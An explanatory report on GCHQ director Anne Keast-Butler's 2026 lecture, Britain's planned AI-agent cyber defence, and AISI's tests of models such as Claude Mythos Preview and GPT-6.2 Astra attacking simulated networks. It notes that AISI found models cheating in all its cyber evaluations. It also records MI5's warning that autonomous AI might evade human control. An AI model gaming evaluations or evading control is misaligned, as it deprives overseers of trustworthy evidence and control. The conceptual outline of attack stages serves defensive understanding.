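# The GCHQ director's May 2026 lecture on AI, and Britain's plan for a cyber defence run by AI agents

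## GCHQ, its cyber centre and the occasion of the lecture

Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) is the British agency responsible for cyber security and signals intelligence, which is intelligence from other people's communications and electronic signals. On 27 May 2026 its director, Anne Keast-Butler, gave the first GCHQ Annual Lecture at Bletchley Park, the country house north-west of London where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. In the lecture, which the news site ThePrint published in full as *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (Keast-Butler, 2026), she called artificial intelligence (AI) "an unstoppable force" and disclosed that GCHQ had drawn up a blueprint for a national cyber defence built on AI agents. In July the government named the resulting programme Cyber Shield.

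### What GCHQ does

The government set up GCHQ in 1919 as the Government Code and Cypher School. It now employs about 7,000 people and has its headquarters in Cheltenham. Its oldest job is interception. According to the College for National Security's *Guide to the UK National Security Community 2025* (2025), a handbook by officials for officials, GCHQ works on how to access, analyse and occasionally disrupt the communications of Britain's adversaries. The Intelligence Services Act 1994 gives it a foreign focus, and the Foreign Secretary issues the warrants under which it uses its surveillance powers. Its intelligence supports counter-terrorism, the fight against organised crime, the armed forces, cyber security and the effort to counter hostile states.

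GCHQ also designs the encryption that protects the government's own secrets. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the lecture, Keast-Butler said this work keeps fighter jets in the air and secures the nuclear deterrent. She also credited GCHQ with pioneering public key cryptography in the 1970s. In this system, which online shopping relies on, a person publishes one key that anyone can use to lock a message and keeps private a second key that unlocks it, so two strangers can communicate secretly without first meeting to agree on a code.

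The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) opened in October 2016 as a part of GCHQ. It has its own chief executive, Richard Horne, its own offices in London and more than 1,000 staff. It is the part of GCHQ that an ordinary business might deal with. It publishes advice, warns organisations about attacks and helps to manage the worst incidents. In *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*, the security minister, Dan Jarvis (2026), said that it had handled more than 200 nationally significant incidents in the previous year, over twice as many as in the year before. The owners of the systems still decide what to do with its advice, and Jarvis said that no government can take those decisions for them.

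The argument for housing a public advice service inside a spy agency is that interception can reveal who is behind an attack and how they work, which a company looking only at its own network may never find out. In March 2024, for example, the government drew on NCSC assessments when it publicly stated that actors affiliated with the Chinese state had targeted British institutions and parliamentarians. But the arrangement also creates a conflict, because a flaw in widely used software is valuable to an agency that wants to get into foreign systems and dangerous to the hospitals and companies at home that run the same software. The director therefore oversees both people who might gain from keeping a flaw secret and people whose job is to get it fixed. If a national defence found flaws in bulk, the agency would have to choose between secrecy and repair more often.

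GCHQ also takes part in offensive cyber operations through the National Cyber Force, which the government established in 2020. The force interferes with the computers, phones and networks that hostile states, terrorists and criminals rely on. National Cyber Force's *About us* describes a partnership between GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence, MI6 and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, with a commander who reports jointly to a general and to the director of GCHQ, although The Record's *Russia conducting daily attacks on UK 'from seabed to cyberspace'* calls it GCHQ's offensive cyber unit. The force's aims include disrupting terrorist groups, countering state disinformation and removing child sexual abuse material from public spaces online. The NCSC's task is to make British systems harder to attack, and GCHQ expects it to deliver the new AI-based defence.

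### How MI5 and MI6 differ

MI6, officially the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), gathers intelligence overseas, mainly from people. Its chief, Blaise Metreweli, described the work as "recruiting and running agents who choose to place their trust in us" (*Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025*). These agents are people who pass on secrets, not AI agents like those in GCHQ's blueprint. Like GCHQ, MI6 comes under the Foreign Secretary.

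MI5, the Security Service, deals with threats to the United Kingdom itself, above all terrorism and the activities of hostile states. It comes under the Home Secretary. It is not an executive agency, so it investigates and works with the police to secure convictions. Its advisory arm, the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), is the NCSC's counterpart for physical and personal threats such as sabotage, theft and drones.

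A single plot can involve all of them. In his speech *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, the head of MI5, Ken McCallum (2025), described how Russian intelligence services recruit strangers on social media, instruct them through encrypted apps and offer to pay them in cryptocurrency. In such a case, MI6 might have a source close to the people giving the orders, GCHQ might pick up traces of the messages, and MI5 would watch the recruits until the police could arrest them. If the plot also involved breaking into a company's computers, the company would turn to the NCSC.

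### The director

Keast-Butler has spent most of her career at MI5. Merton College's *Ms Anne Keast-Butler appointed as Honorary Fellow* records that she started at the Oxford college in 1988 and studied mathematics there. According to the college's *Ms Anne Keast-Butler*, she then held operational posts at MI5, spent two years on loan to GCHQ running its work against terrorists and organised criminals, and worked in Whitehall, where she helped to launch the National Cyber Security Programme. She returned to senior posts at MI5 and rose to deputy director general, responsible for all its operational and investigative work, including its response to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

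In April 2023 the government announced that Anne Keast-Butler would succeed Sir Jeremy Fleming at GCHQ. She is the agency's 17th director. Merton College's *Mertonian Anne Keast-Butler becomes first female Director of GCHQ* (2023) notes that she is the first woman in the post. She speaks about Russian operations from years of direct responsibility. Her career does not include AI research, so what she says about the direction of AI presumably rests on GCHQ's specialists and on the partnerships with leading AI companies that she mentioned in the lecture.

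### A public speech, and why at Bletchley Park

Keast-Butler told her audience that heads of intelligence agencies rarely speak in public. This is because an adversary who learns how an agency works can take steps to avoid it, so the agencies keep most of their work and the names of most of their staff secret. The government did not publicly confirm that MI6 existed until 1992.

By 2026, though, it was an exaggeration to call such speeches "rare". McCallum gives a threat update every year, and Metreweli said in December that MI6 would continue to speak publicly. With the Bletchley lecture, the heads of all three agencies had made major speeches within about seven months. Sims reported in the trade magazine *Security Matters* that GCHQ's director will also use the lecture each year to set out the agency's assessment of the threats.

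The chiefs give these speeches because they want something from people outside their agencies. Metreweli talked of needing the public's trust and support. Keast-Butler wanted businesses to improve their security immediately and technology companies to work with GCHQ. Such speeches combine assessment with appeal, and the audience cannot inspect the intelligence behind them. McCallum said he could not list MI5's most recent disruptions, and the National Cyber Force does not confirm what happens in its operations because, it says, doing so would help adversaries build better defences. Anyone who wants to test the claims has to rely on court cases, technical reports and the findings of other governments.

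Bletchley Park was GCHQ's wartime home, and Keast-Butler built the lecture around Alastair Denniston, the agency's first director. In January 1939, months before the war began, Denniston wrote to the head of Newnham College, a women's college in Cambridge, to ask for its best talent. Three quarters of the staff he assembled at Bletchley were women. Their machines included the Bombe and the Colossus, which many regard as the first programmable electronic digital computer. In 1941, before the United States entered the war, Denniston shared Britain's codebreaking secrets with American visitors to Bletchley. Keast-Butler traced the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, back to that decision.

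Each part of the story supports something she was asking for: early preparation, new technology or partnership. The Record reported that GCHQ picked the site to evoke the urgency and inventiveness of the wartime response. The house also hosted the first international AI Safety Summit in 2023.

The parallel is weaker on ownership, as Keast-Butler conceded when she said that the days of state-owned supercomputers like Colossus are long gone. Denniston's organisation owned the most advanced machines of its time, but in 2026 private companies, most of them American, build the most advanced AI, and GCHQ has to persuade them to cooperate.

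### The basic terms, with one example

NCSC's *Advent Glossary* (2018) defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw in software, a system or a process. In computing, the flaw is usually an error in a program's code or a careless setting. The keypad on the front door of a block of flats would have a vulnerability if, through the manufacturer's mistake, holding down two particular keys at once opened the door without the code.

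An exploit is a method or tool that makes use of a vulnerability. A burglar who suspects that a keypad has a flaw cannot get in until he has worked out which keys to press and for how long, and that method is his exploit. Software exploits are often small programs, so one person can write one and thousands can use it.

A patch is a correction that a software manufacturer sends out. It protects only the users who install it, and it can put the rest at greater risk, because anyone can compare the old version with the new one to find the flaw. Releasing a patch therefore starts a race between the users installing it and the attackers studying it. Sometimes attackers find a flaw before the manufacturer knows about it, so no patch exists yet. Specialists call this a zero-day vulnerability.

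An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work towards a goal over many steps, checking the result of each step before choosing the next. In the example, a chatbot could explain in writing how keypads work, but an agent could test one, read the manual, try another combination and move on to the next building without anyone directing each move. A burglar could use an agent to look for a way in, and the landlord could use one to report the fault or install the patch.

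If the same model of keypad guards the control room of an electricity grid, it is protecting critical national infrastructure. The government's definition, which NPSA's *Critical National Infrastructure* reproduces, covers facilities, systems, networks and essential workers whose loss or compromise could do major damage to essential services or significantly affect national security, defence or the functioning of the state. Belonging to an important industry is not enough, so the electricity company's canteen booking system would almost certainly not qualify.

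### From October 2025 to May 2026

On 16 October 2025, about seven months before the lecture, McCallum, the head of MI5, said the number of people it was investigating for involvement in state threats had risen 35% in a year. He said that states were using AI to improve their cyber attacks. More unusually for the head of a security service, he also raised possible future risks from autonomous AI systems that might evade human control, but said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios".

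In her first speech as chief of MI6, on 15 December, Metreweli said that Britain was operating in "a space between peace and war" and that Russia was using tactics just below the threshold of war, the level of harm at which a state would treat an act as an armed attack. Keast-Butler repeated the phrase about peace and war in May, after noting that the three agencies pool their insights and see the world in similar ways, so the chiefs' agreement does not amount to three independent confirmations.

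On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available, because the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. Under *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix their own flaws first. In October it replaced this arrangement with a wider scheme under which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access.

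Two weeks after the April announcement, the government held CYBERUK, its annual cyber security conference, in Glasgow. ADS Advance's *UK urged to take AI cyber threats seriously* (2026) reported that Horne's keynote was about rapid technological change dominated by AI. On the same day, 22 April, Jarvis cited Mythos, said "agentic AI has arrived" and committed the government to building AI-powered cyber defences on a national scale.

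Keast-Butler spoke five weeks later. She named no AI model, but she said the latest frontier AI (the most capable general models) was "rapidly unearthing fault lines" in everyday technology, which fits what Anthropic had described. She also said GCHQ had developed its blueprint "in the past few months". If so, the work was probably under way when Jarvis made his commitment in Glasgow, and may have begun before the public had heard of Mythos.

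## What the director said and how it was reported

Keast-Butler's lecture runs to more than 2,000 words, and she cited no source for most of what she said about threats. She credited two statements to intelligence: that the war in Ukraine has killed almost half a million Russian soldiers, and that Britain's adversaries do not trust one another. For a few others she pointed to press reports or to facts anyone can look up.

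ThePrint labelled the text it published "unedited". GCHQ published its own transcript, *GCHQ Annual Lecture 2026 as delivered*, and Rowe directed readers to it in *GCHQ on cyber, AI*. Press quotations occasionally differ from ThePrint's text by a word, such as "quicker" for "faster". Some of the larger differences between the lecture and the coverage seem to come from extracts that GCHQ gave many journalists before she spoke.

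### From Denniston to the Five Eyes

The opening story about Alastair Denniston is the best documented part of the lecture. It rests on his letters to and from Newnham College, and Keast-Butler named some of the people who then worked at Bletchley, including the codebreaker Joan Clarke and the linguist Elizabeth Reed. She set the story beside a claim that "the risk of miscalculation is as high as I've ever seen it". Miscalculation here means that one government misjudges what another will tolerate, so that an act meant to stay short of war starts one. Her only support for the claim was her three decades in national security. That experience gives it some weight, since a person in her posts sees far more reporting than the public does, but she mentioned no near miss that would let an outsider judge whether 2026 is more dangerous than, say, 2022.

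Technology came next and took up the largest share of the lecture. She presented automated warfare "from Ukraine to Iran" as something the audience would recognise from the headlines, so that remark relied on public reporting. She said that "algorithms are weaponised" without saying by whom, and she called China a tech superpower without giving an example. She also said that frontier AI was exposing weaknesses in everyday technology. She named no specific flaw, but Anthropic's April announcement supports this claim.

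She spent longer on data than the headlines suggest. She argued that data is now "a strategic asset" because the amount of it keeps growing and AI keeps getting faster at extracting value from it. That argument doesn't depend on secret evidence, since a stolen archive of millions of records is of little use to a spy service without the staff to read it, but becomes much more useful once software can read it. The same reasoning gives GCHQ a motive to collect data, and Keast-Butler said that the agency exploits "ever greater volumes, velocity and variety of data". She added that China "certainly" recognises the value of data, but gave no evidence for this.

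She also discussed quantum technology, which exploits the behaviour of matter and light at the smallest scales. She said quantum sensors, which pick up very faint physical signals, are already "here", and that GCHQ's work with universities and industry is identifying "the fingerprints of stealth, such as detecting missile launches". She named no project or result. She said quantum computers, once operational, will finish in seconds tasks that now take years.

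That is true only of certain kinds of problem, but breaking today's public key cryptography is one of them. A public key is safe to publish because an ordinary computer would take impossibly long to work out the private key from it. A large enough quantum computer could do it quickly, so the technique that GCHQ pioneered in the 1970s now needs replacing. Keast-Butler said that practical quantum technology had always been "a decade away" and that this had changed. But her example was the sensors, and progress with sensors does not show that code-breaking computers are any closer. She gave no date for those computers, but asked businesses to start replacing their encryption now, on the NCSC's timetable, because the work takes a long time.

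She said over ten thousand new objects had gone into space since she became director three years earlier. This is one of the few numbers in the lecture, and anyone can check it against public satellite catalogues. She gave no figures for her statement that China and Russia are investing heavily in space for both peace and war. She also mentioned "reports of satellite imagery underpinning Iranian attacks in the Gulf", but did not say whether GCHQ had confirmed them. Computer Weekly left out the word "reports" in *National cyber shield could be ready in five years* and presented Iran's use of the images as fact. She closed the technology section by arguing that a country can control its digital future without shutting out foreign products.

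The lecture's section on Russia lists sabotage, assassination attempts, cyber attacks, smuggled technology and threats to undersea cables, but describes no specific cases. The American news agency AP (2026) added that Sweden, Poland, Denmark and Norway had accused Russian-linked hackers of targeting their infrastructure, and The Record mentioned a Russian submarine operation that Britain had disclosed in April. Keast-Butler also gave no count of cyber attacks. The Independent's *GCHQ draws up plans for world-first national AI cyber defence system* (2026) reports about four nationally significant attacks a week, a figure from Richard Horne of the NCSC that is consistent with the total of just over 200 a year that Jarvis had cited in April.

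The only openly new intelligence she gave was the death toll of almost half a million Russian soldiers. She did not describe its source, method or margin of error. Reuters' *UK and allies have narrowing window to stay ahead in tech race* (2026) notes that neither side publishes its casualties, and that Western assessments agree only that hundreds of thousands of men have been killed and wounded on each side. That total includes the wounded, who usually outnumber the dead, so it does not confirm her figure. Even if her figure is exactly right, it is evidence about the war in Ukraine and does not show how much Russia is doing in Britain.

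She then asked people to replace their passwords with passkeys and society at large to make cyber security "ten times more urgent", a slogan rather than a measurement. She ended on alliances, in the 80th anniversary year of UKUSA, the intelligence-sharing partnership between GCHQ and America's National Security Agency. She called the Five Eyes the partnership "most feared by our adversaries" and said intelligence shows that those adversaries, by contrast, have "strained, transactional partnerships". She did not name the countries she meant or give an example, and a British audience would be glad to hear the claim. AP contrasted her praise of the American alliance with the strain that President Donald Trump's foreign policy has put on it, though she mentioned neither Trump nor any strain.

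### How GCHQ uses AI

Keast-Butler devoted one sentence to GCHQ's own use of AI. She said the agency is embedding frontier AI deeper into its operations, "responsibly and ethically", to enhance algorithms, translate foreign languages and find "needles in haystacks".

An agency that intercepts messages in dozens of languages collects more than its linguists can read. A model can produce a rough translation of everything so that the linguists can concentrate on what matters. The director's phrase "enhance algorithms" is vague. Computer Weekly took it to refer to the software GCHQ uses to analyse the data it collects, which is plausible, but she did not say so.

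Finding needles in haystacks means searching a huge collection for a few relevant items, so small error rates matter a great deal. Suppose ten messages out of ten million are important. A model that catches all ten but also wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless messages will produce about 10,000 false alarms. Analysts would have to read a thousand innocent messages for each real find. If they acted on the flagged messages without checking them, they would nearly always be acting against the wrong person. A great deal therefore depends on who checks the results, which the phrase "responsibly and ethically" does not specify.

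GCHQ was more forthcoming in 2021, under her predecessor. *Pioneering a New National Security*, the agency's paper on the ethics of AI, described a model called augmented intelligence, in which software gathers information and flags what looks significant, an analyst reviews it, and no action follows automatically. The paper's stated reason was that AI was not yet sophisticated enough to be trusted with independent decisions about individuals. It made an exception for cyber defence, where a system often has to respond almost instantly and few analysts would want a firewall to wait for a person to approve its decision.

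GCHQ said it kept people in charge because of a limit on what AI could do. AI has improved enormously since 2021, and Keast-Butler did not say whether that limit still justifies the rule.

### What she left out

She came closest to discussing oversight in a sentence near the end, where she said that everything GCHQ does is "legal, responsible and proportionate". She did not name any of the four bodies that, according to GCHQ, check this. The Intelligence and Security Committee reports to Parliament on the agency's operations and spending. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office oversees its use of surveillance powers, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints from people who believe it has acted unlawfully against them, and the Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law. An independent judicial commissioner must also approve each interception warrant.

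The change Keast-Butler announced bears directly on those arrangements, but she did not mention them. That does not mean they have lapsed, and a short public lecture cannot cover everything. In 2021 GCHQ undertook to assess the intrusion into privacy each time it considered using operational data to train or test AI, and to let the Commissioner's office audit those assessments. In 2026 Keast-Butler spoke of new partnerships with frontier AI laboratories, which are private companies. She did not say whether their models handle intercepted material, or who would audit that use if they do.

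She also did not say whether Britain uses AI offensively, though she warned about weaponised algorithms. She said the National Cyber Force carries out "high-impact cyber operations – every single day", but did not say whether it uses AI in them or what limits would apply if it did. Her three examples of AI at GCHQ all concern handling information, but the "operations" into which the agency is embedding AI could include attacks.

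### "Weaponised" and "unstoppable"

AP's report of the lecture opened by describing AI as "an unstoppable force" that "is being weaponized" just short of traditional warfare. Both ideas are in the lecture, but they are nearly 500 words apart. Newsday (2026) and the Texas broadcaster KSAT carried slightly different versions of the report.

Early in the lecture, just after her remark about Ukraine and Iran, Keast-Butler said that technology companies are releasing AI-driven innovations at a remarkable pace, "as algorithms are weaponised often just below the threshold of traditional warfare". An algorithm is any set of rules that a computer follows, so the word covers much more than AI, including the software that decides which posts people see on social media. The Record seems to have understood her partly in that sense, since its report mentions "the algorithms shaping public opinion". Her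 "as" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the companies' releases cause the weaponising or only that the two are happening at the same time.

The director called AI "unstoppable" after she had moved on to the blueprint for a national defence and GCHQ's use of AI for translation and search. She said, "AI is an unstoppable force with great opportunity," and added, "But it's also a force with risks." She then spoke of a duty to "harness and secure it for good". In that context, "unstoppable" supports a case for adopting AI.

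When the two passages are combined, the director appears to believe that nobody can stop the weaponising of AI, which she did not say. The merged version exaggerates her meaning without reversing it, because she did warn of risks and, a little earlier, of "peril". AP also printed both passages accurately lower down, although it joined them with "she added", as though one directly followed the other. CyberScoop's *UK spy chief labels AI ‘unstoppable force’* altered more. In its opening sentence AI "allows tech to be" weaponised, a causal claim she had not made, and the word "often" is missing from the quotation. British readers were more likely to get the milder reading. LBC's *AI is ‘unstoppable force’ that the UK must harness for good* put the duty to harness AI in the headline, and Reuters quoted the sentence about opportunity in full.

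### The window, the shield and the five years

Keast-Butler used the phrase "narrowing window" in a sentence about "technology and data" that named no rival for Britain and its allies to stay ahead of. Journalists named different ones. News Times' *China closing cyber gap with West, Britain's spy chief warns* (2026) named China, a fair inference because she mentioned China a few lines later. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The U.K.'s top spy says the window to stay ahead of China*, added Russia, as did Computer Weekly's *UK has 'narrowing window' to stay ahead of tech threats*. The lecture offers less basis for including Russia, which it describes as carrying out sabotage and smuggling Western technology, not as being about to overtake the West.

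In the lecture, the director spoke of a "national cyber defence capability" and did not use the words "cyber shield". Computer Weekly credited the name to Jarvis, but the published text of his April speech does not contain it either. At the time of that speech, Computer Weekly wrote only that the planned capability "has been dubbed" the national cyber shield, without saying by whom. The name therefore seems to have circulated among officials and journalists for about three months before the NCSC used it in setting out its plans in July.

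The five-year date has no visible source. The Independent wrote, without quoting or naming anyone, that officials hoped to have the system running within five years. Computer Weekly reported this as a plan rather than a hope. ITPro's *UK wants an AI-powered anti-hacking system* attributed the date to "reports", while Newsday said only "several years". Officials probably briefed reporters on the project alongside the lecture. A briefing would also explain two other details in The Independent that the director did not mention: that the system is thought to be the first of its kind in the world, and that it should make attacks like the one on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover much less likely. The date may still be right, but she did not publicly commit to it. TechRadar's headline, *GCHQ debuts world-first AI cyber defense system to detect threats*, went furthest, presenting a blueprint as a system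 already launched.

The lecture also does not contain the warning that the West risks losing in cyberspace. AP reported the warning without quotation marks before the director spoke, in a preview that drew on GCHQ's extracts. It was probably AP's paraphrase of those extracts or of a conversation with officials. In the preview and in KSAT's version, Britain and its allies risk losing "a conflict", which could be a future one. In Newsday's later version, the West risks losing "the conflict", as if it were already under way. The closest she came in the lecture was to say that people should prepare so that they do not walk "onto the frontline without armour". Another phrase from the previews, "increasingly brazen behaviour", is also missing from the text, so she or her staff may have cut some lines before she spoke.

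Press reports also hardened what she said about Russia. She spoke of "daily hybrid activity", which The Record reported as daily attacks and TechRadar as a daily hybrid war. She probably chose the word "activity" deliberately, because such activity stays below the threshold of war. MCAC's *High-Level British Spy Warns of Expanding Russia Threat* (2026), a New York Times story reposted by an intelligence centre in Maryland, reports that President Putin "appears to be pursuing a wider conflict in Europe" as his army fails to gain ground. Keast-Butler said that Putin was going backwards on the battlefield and that Russia was scaling up its activity elsewhere, but she did not say that one caused the other.

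## How AI is used in attacks short of war

In computer security, weaponising a vulnerability means turning knowledge of a flaw into a working exploit. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* uses the verb in this sense when it describes Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic held back in April 2026. Keast-Butler's phrase "algorithms are weaponised" was looser and could cover a model that writes an exploit, an agent that carries out a whole break-in, or software that fills social media with false stories. People did all of this by hand before AI, so AI's importance depends on how much faster, cheaper or better it makes the work.

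Such attacks suit a state that wants to stay short of war, because they rarely kill anyone and the culprit can deny them. AI may make denial easier. If a spy service and a lone criminal both run the same free tool, they will leave similar traces, so investigators will find it harder to tell them apart.

### The stages of an intrusion

The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors' attacks, but unlikely to change what those actors want. AI helps more at some stages of an attack than at others.

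An intruder starts by finding out which of a target's systems face the internet, what software they run and who works there. This reconnaissance is mostly reading and sorting, which language models do well, so a gang that once had to pick a few promising victims can now look over thousands. In its first forecast about AI, which looked ahead to 2025, the NCSC already said that AI was helping attackers with reconnaissance and with social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access.

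Attackers can next use a model to search a program's code for flaws, and the better models can also write the exploit. City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK's national infrastructure* reported an NCSC warning that the time between discovering a flaw and weaponising it had already fallen to days, and that AI could cut it to hours. An organisation that updates its systems once a month could be attacked well before its next update.

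Attackers can often get in with a leaked or factory-set password, without using an exploit. An AI agent can try weak passwords on one system after another around the clock, and a model can write a convincing email in the victim's language.

Once inside a network, the intruder usually has an ordinary employee's access and wants an administrator's, which gives control of every machine. Getting it means moving from computer to computer. Every network is different and each step depends on what the last one revealed, so this stage has traditionally needed an experienced person. Agents can do that person's work, so this is probably where they make the biggest difference.

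The last stage is theft or disruption. AI probably adds least to the act itself, because copying or scrambling files was already fast, but a thief can use it afterwards to sort through the stolen data. Some malware (hostile software) now queries a model while it runs. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* cites LameHug, a program linked to the Russian hacking group APT28, which used a language model to generate its commands.

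### Disinformation

AI makes false articles, pictures and voices cheaper to produce, but how much they influence people is harder to determine. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, published a study of AI persuasion in the journal *Science* in December 2025. Nearly 77,000 people took part, most of them in conversations with AI models about political issues. The models shifted opinions, and the training and prompting that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

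Those people had agreed to take part, though, and they read what the model wrote. A hostile state must first find an audience, and most people scroll past most of what they see. Evidence that any real AI-made campaign has changed many minds is much thinner than the evidence on hacking.

### What the tests of Claude Mythos found

AISI has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. Its simpler tests are "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden data. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, but a year later Mythos succeeded at such tasks 73% of the time.

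Each of these tasks tests a single skill. To test a whole attack, AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called The Last Ones. An attacker must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Scores were still rising at that limit, so AISI expects that a higher limit would improve them.

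The network was an easy target. AISI had planted vulnerabilities for the models to find, nobody was defending the network, and models weren't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. Mythos also failed to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office computers, so the test revealed little about its skill with industrial controls.

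Another company's model soon showed similar gains. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to finish one of AISI's simulated attacks. A newer version of Mythos then completed all the simulations AISI had at the time, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

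AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete four times out of five, measured by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, AISI had estimated eight months. Task length would grow nearly sixfold in a year at the newer rate, compared with nearly threefold at the older one. Mythos and GPT-5.5 exceeded even the faster trend, but AISI could not yet tell whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

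Ministers drew a broader conclusion in a letter to businesses of 15 April, which Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks* reported. They said that attacks had been the work of a small pool of highly skilled criminals and that advanced tools could now replicate those skills. That may well be right, but The Last Ones did not test it. AISI's specialists set up a model and let it work alone, so the test did not measure how far an unskilled criminal would get with the same model.

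AISI had planted the flaws in The Last Ones, so the results there do not show how well Mythos finds unknown flaws in real software. A much-quoted figure from Mozilla comes closer to showing this. Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser with the help of Mythos, compared with 22 in an earlier version with Opus 4.6, according to TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive' for UK cyber security*. But the versions differed, and the totals also depend on how hard people looked and which errors they counted. For an attacker, skill at exploiting flaws may matter more than skill at finding them, since many organisations have not yet patched flaws that are already publicly listed.

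### Zero Energy, the hardened network

AISI then spent five months working with the American security company SpecterOps to build a much harder target, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The administrator has a dedicated workstation, the computers sign or encrypt their internal traffic, and security software monitors each machine. This time the builders did not deliberately include a way in. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

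On 1 December 2026, AISI published results for three OpenAI models in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Each model was told only to obtain the scrambled password of the administrator who controls the research computers. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

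The attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

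Engadget wrote that the model "broke in", which gives it too much credit. A mistake in the setup of a router let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no passwords. The test therefore says a great deal about moving around inside a network and little about getting into one. Several other conditions also made the task easier:

- The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that OpenAI puts on its public versions.
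- No security team, human or AI, was watching or responding.
- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked the security updates issued from September 2026 onwards.

The network was also small and had no real users or cloud services. Most companies rely on cloud services, so success on this network might not carry over to theirs.

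However, AISI regards the results as a minimum, because a bigger budget or a human guide might have improved them. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

Results are more mixed when models are tested on real software and hardware, as the security company Irregular did in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and on hard ones from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level, "Elite". GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones (30%), so the difficulty ratings are evidently rough. Still, a model that fails more than a third of the easy challenges is less formidable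 than 11 successes out of 11 would suggest.

Cheating can also make such scores misleading. In July, AISI said it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. A success is therefore weak evidence of capability until someone has checked how the model achieved it.

### What attackers were doing in autumn 2026

On 24 November, a week before AISI published these results, the NCSC issued an alert, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). The agency had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers used what the NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks, software packages that direct a group of AI agents to probe a network. Security testers developed these packages to find weaknesses before criminals did. Attackers most often used one called Artex,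 which was reportedly also used in an attack on the European Commission. Some of the British incidents led to intrusions and disrupted the victims' work, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*.

The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses used in the attacks was new and that the tools gave "no new capability" to a typical attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* adds that the attackers mostly got in through default or leaked passwords and careless settings, rather than by exploiting known software flaws. But the attacks had become faster and cheaper, because attackers could combine a free framework with a cheap AI model.

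The phrase "a marked rise" gives no figure. The security firm Infrawatch counted 10,848 services running such frameworks on 8,105 machines, but legitimate testers use them too, so the count reflects the tools' popularity rather than the number of attacks. ITPro reported that the security company CrowdStrike had found Vapor Panda, a group with links to China, using AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in 11 days, or about 18 a day. This is a better indication of scale, though it does not show how many of the attacks succeeded.

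In late November, a serious attack also hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. Millions of claimants were in their fifth day without many of its online services when TRT Haber reported on it in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Both TRT Haber and Engadget described the attack as AI-powered, but neither explained what the AI did, and the government had not said who was responsible, so it is too early to use the case as evidence of what AI adds.

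The alert repeated the main argument of the NCSC's annual review, published on 3 November. *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the technology trade association techUK, quotes the review: "AI did not create these cyber security weaknesses; it revealed them." A second techUK summary, *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, adds that none of the AI use the NCSC had observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack.

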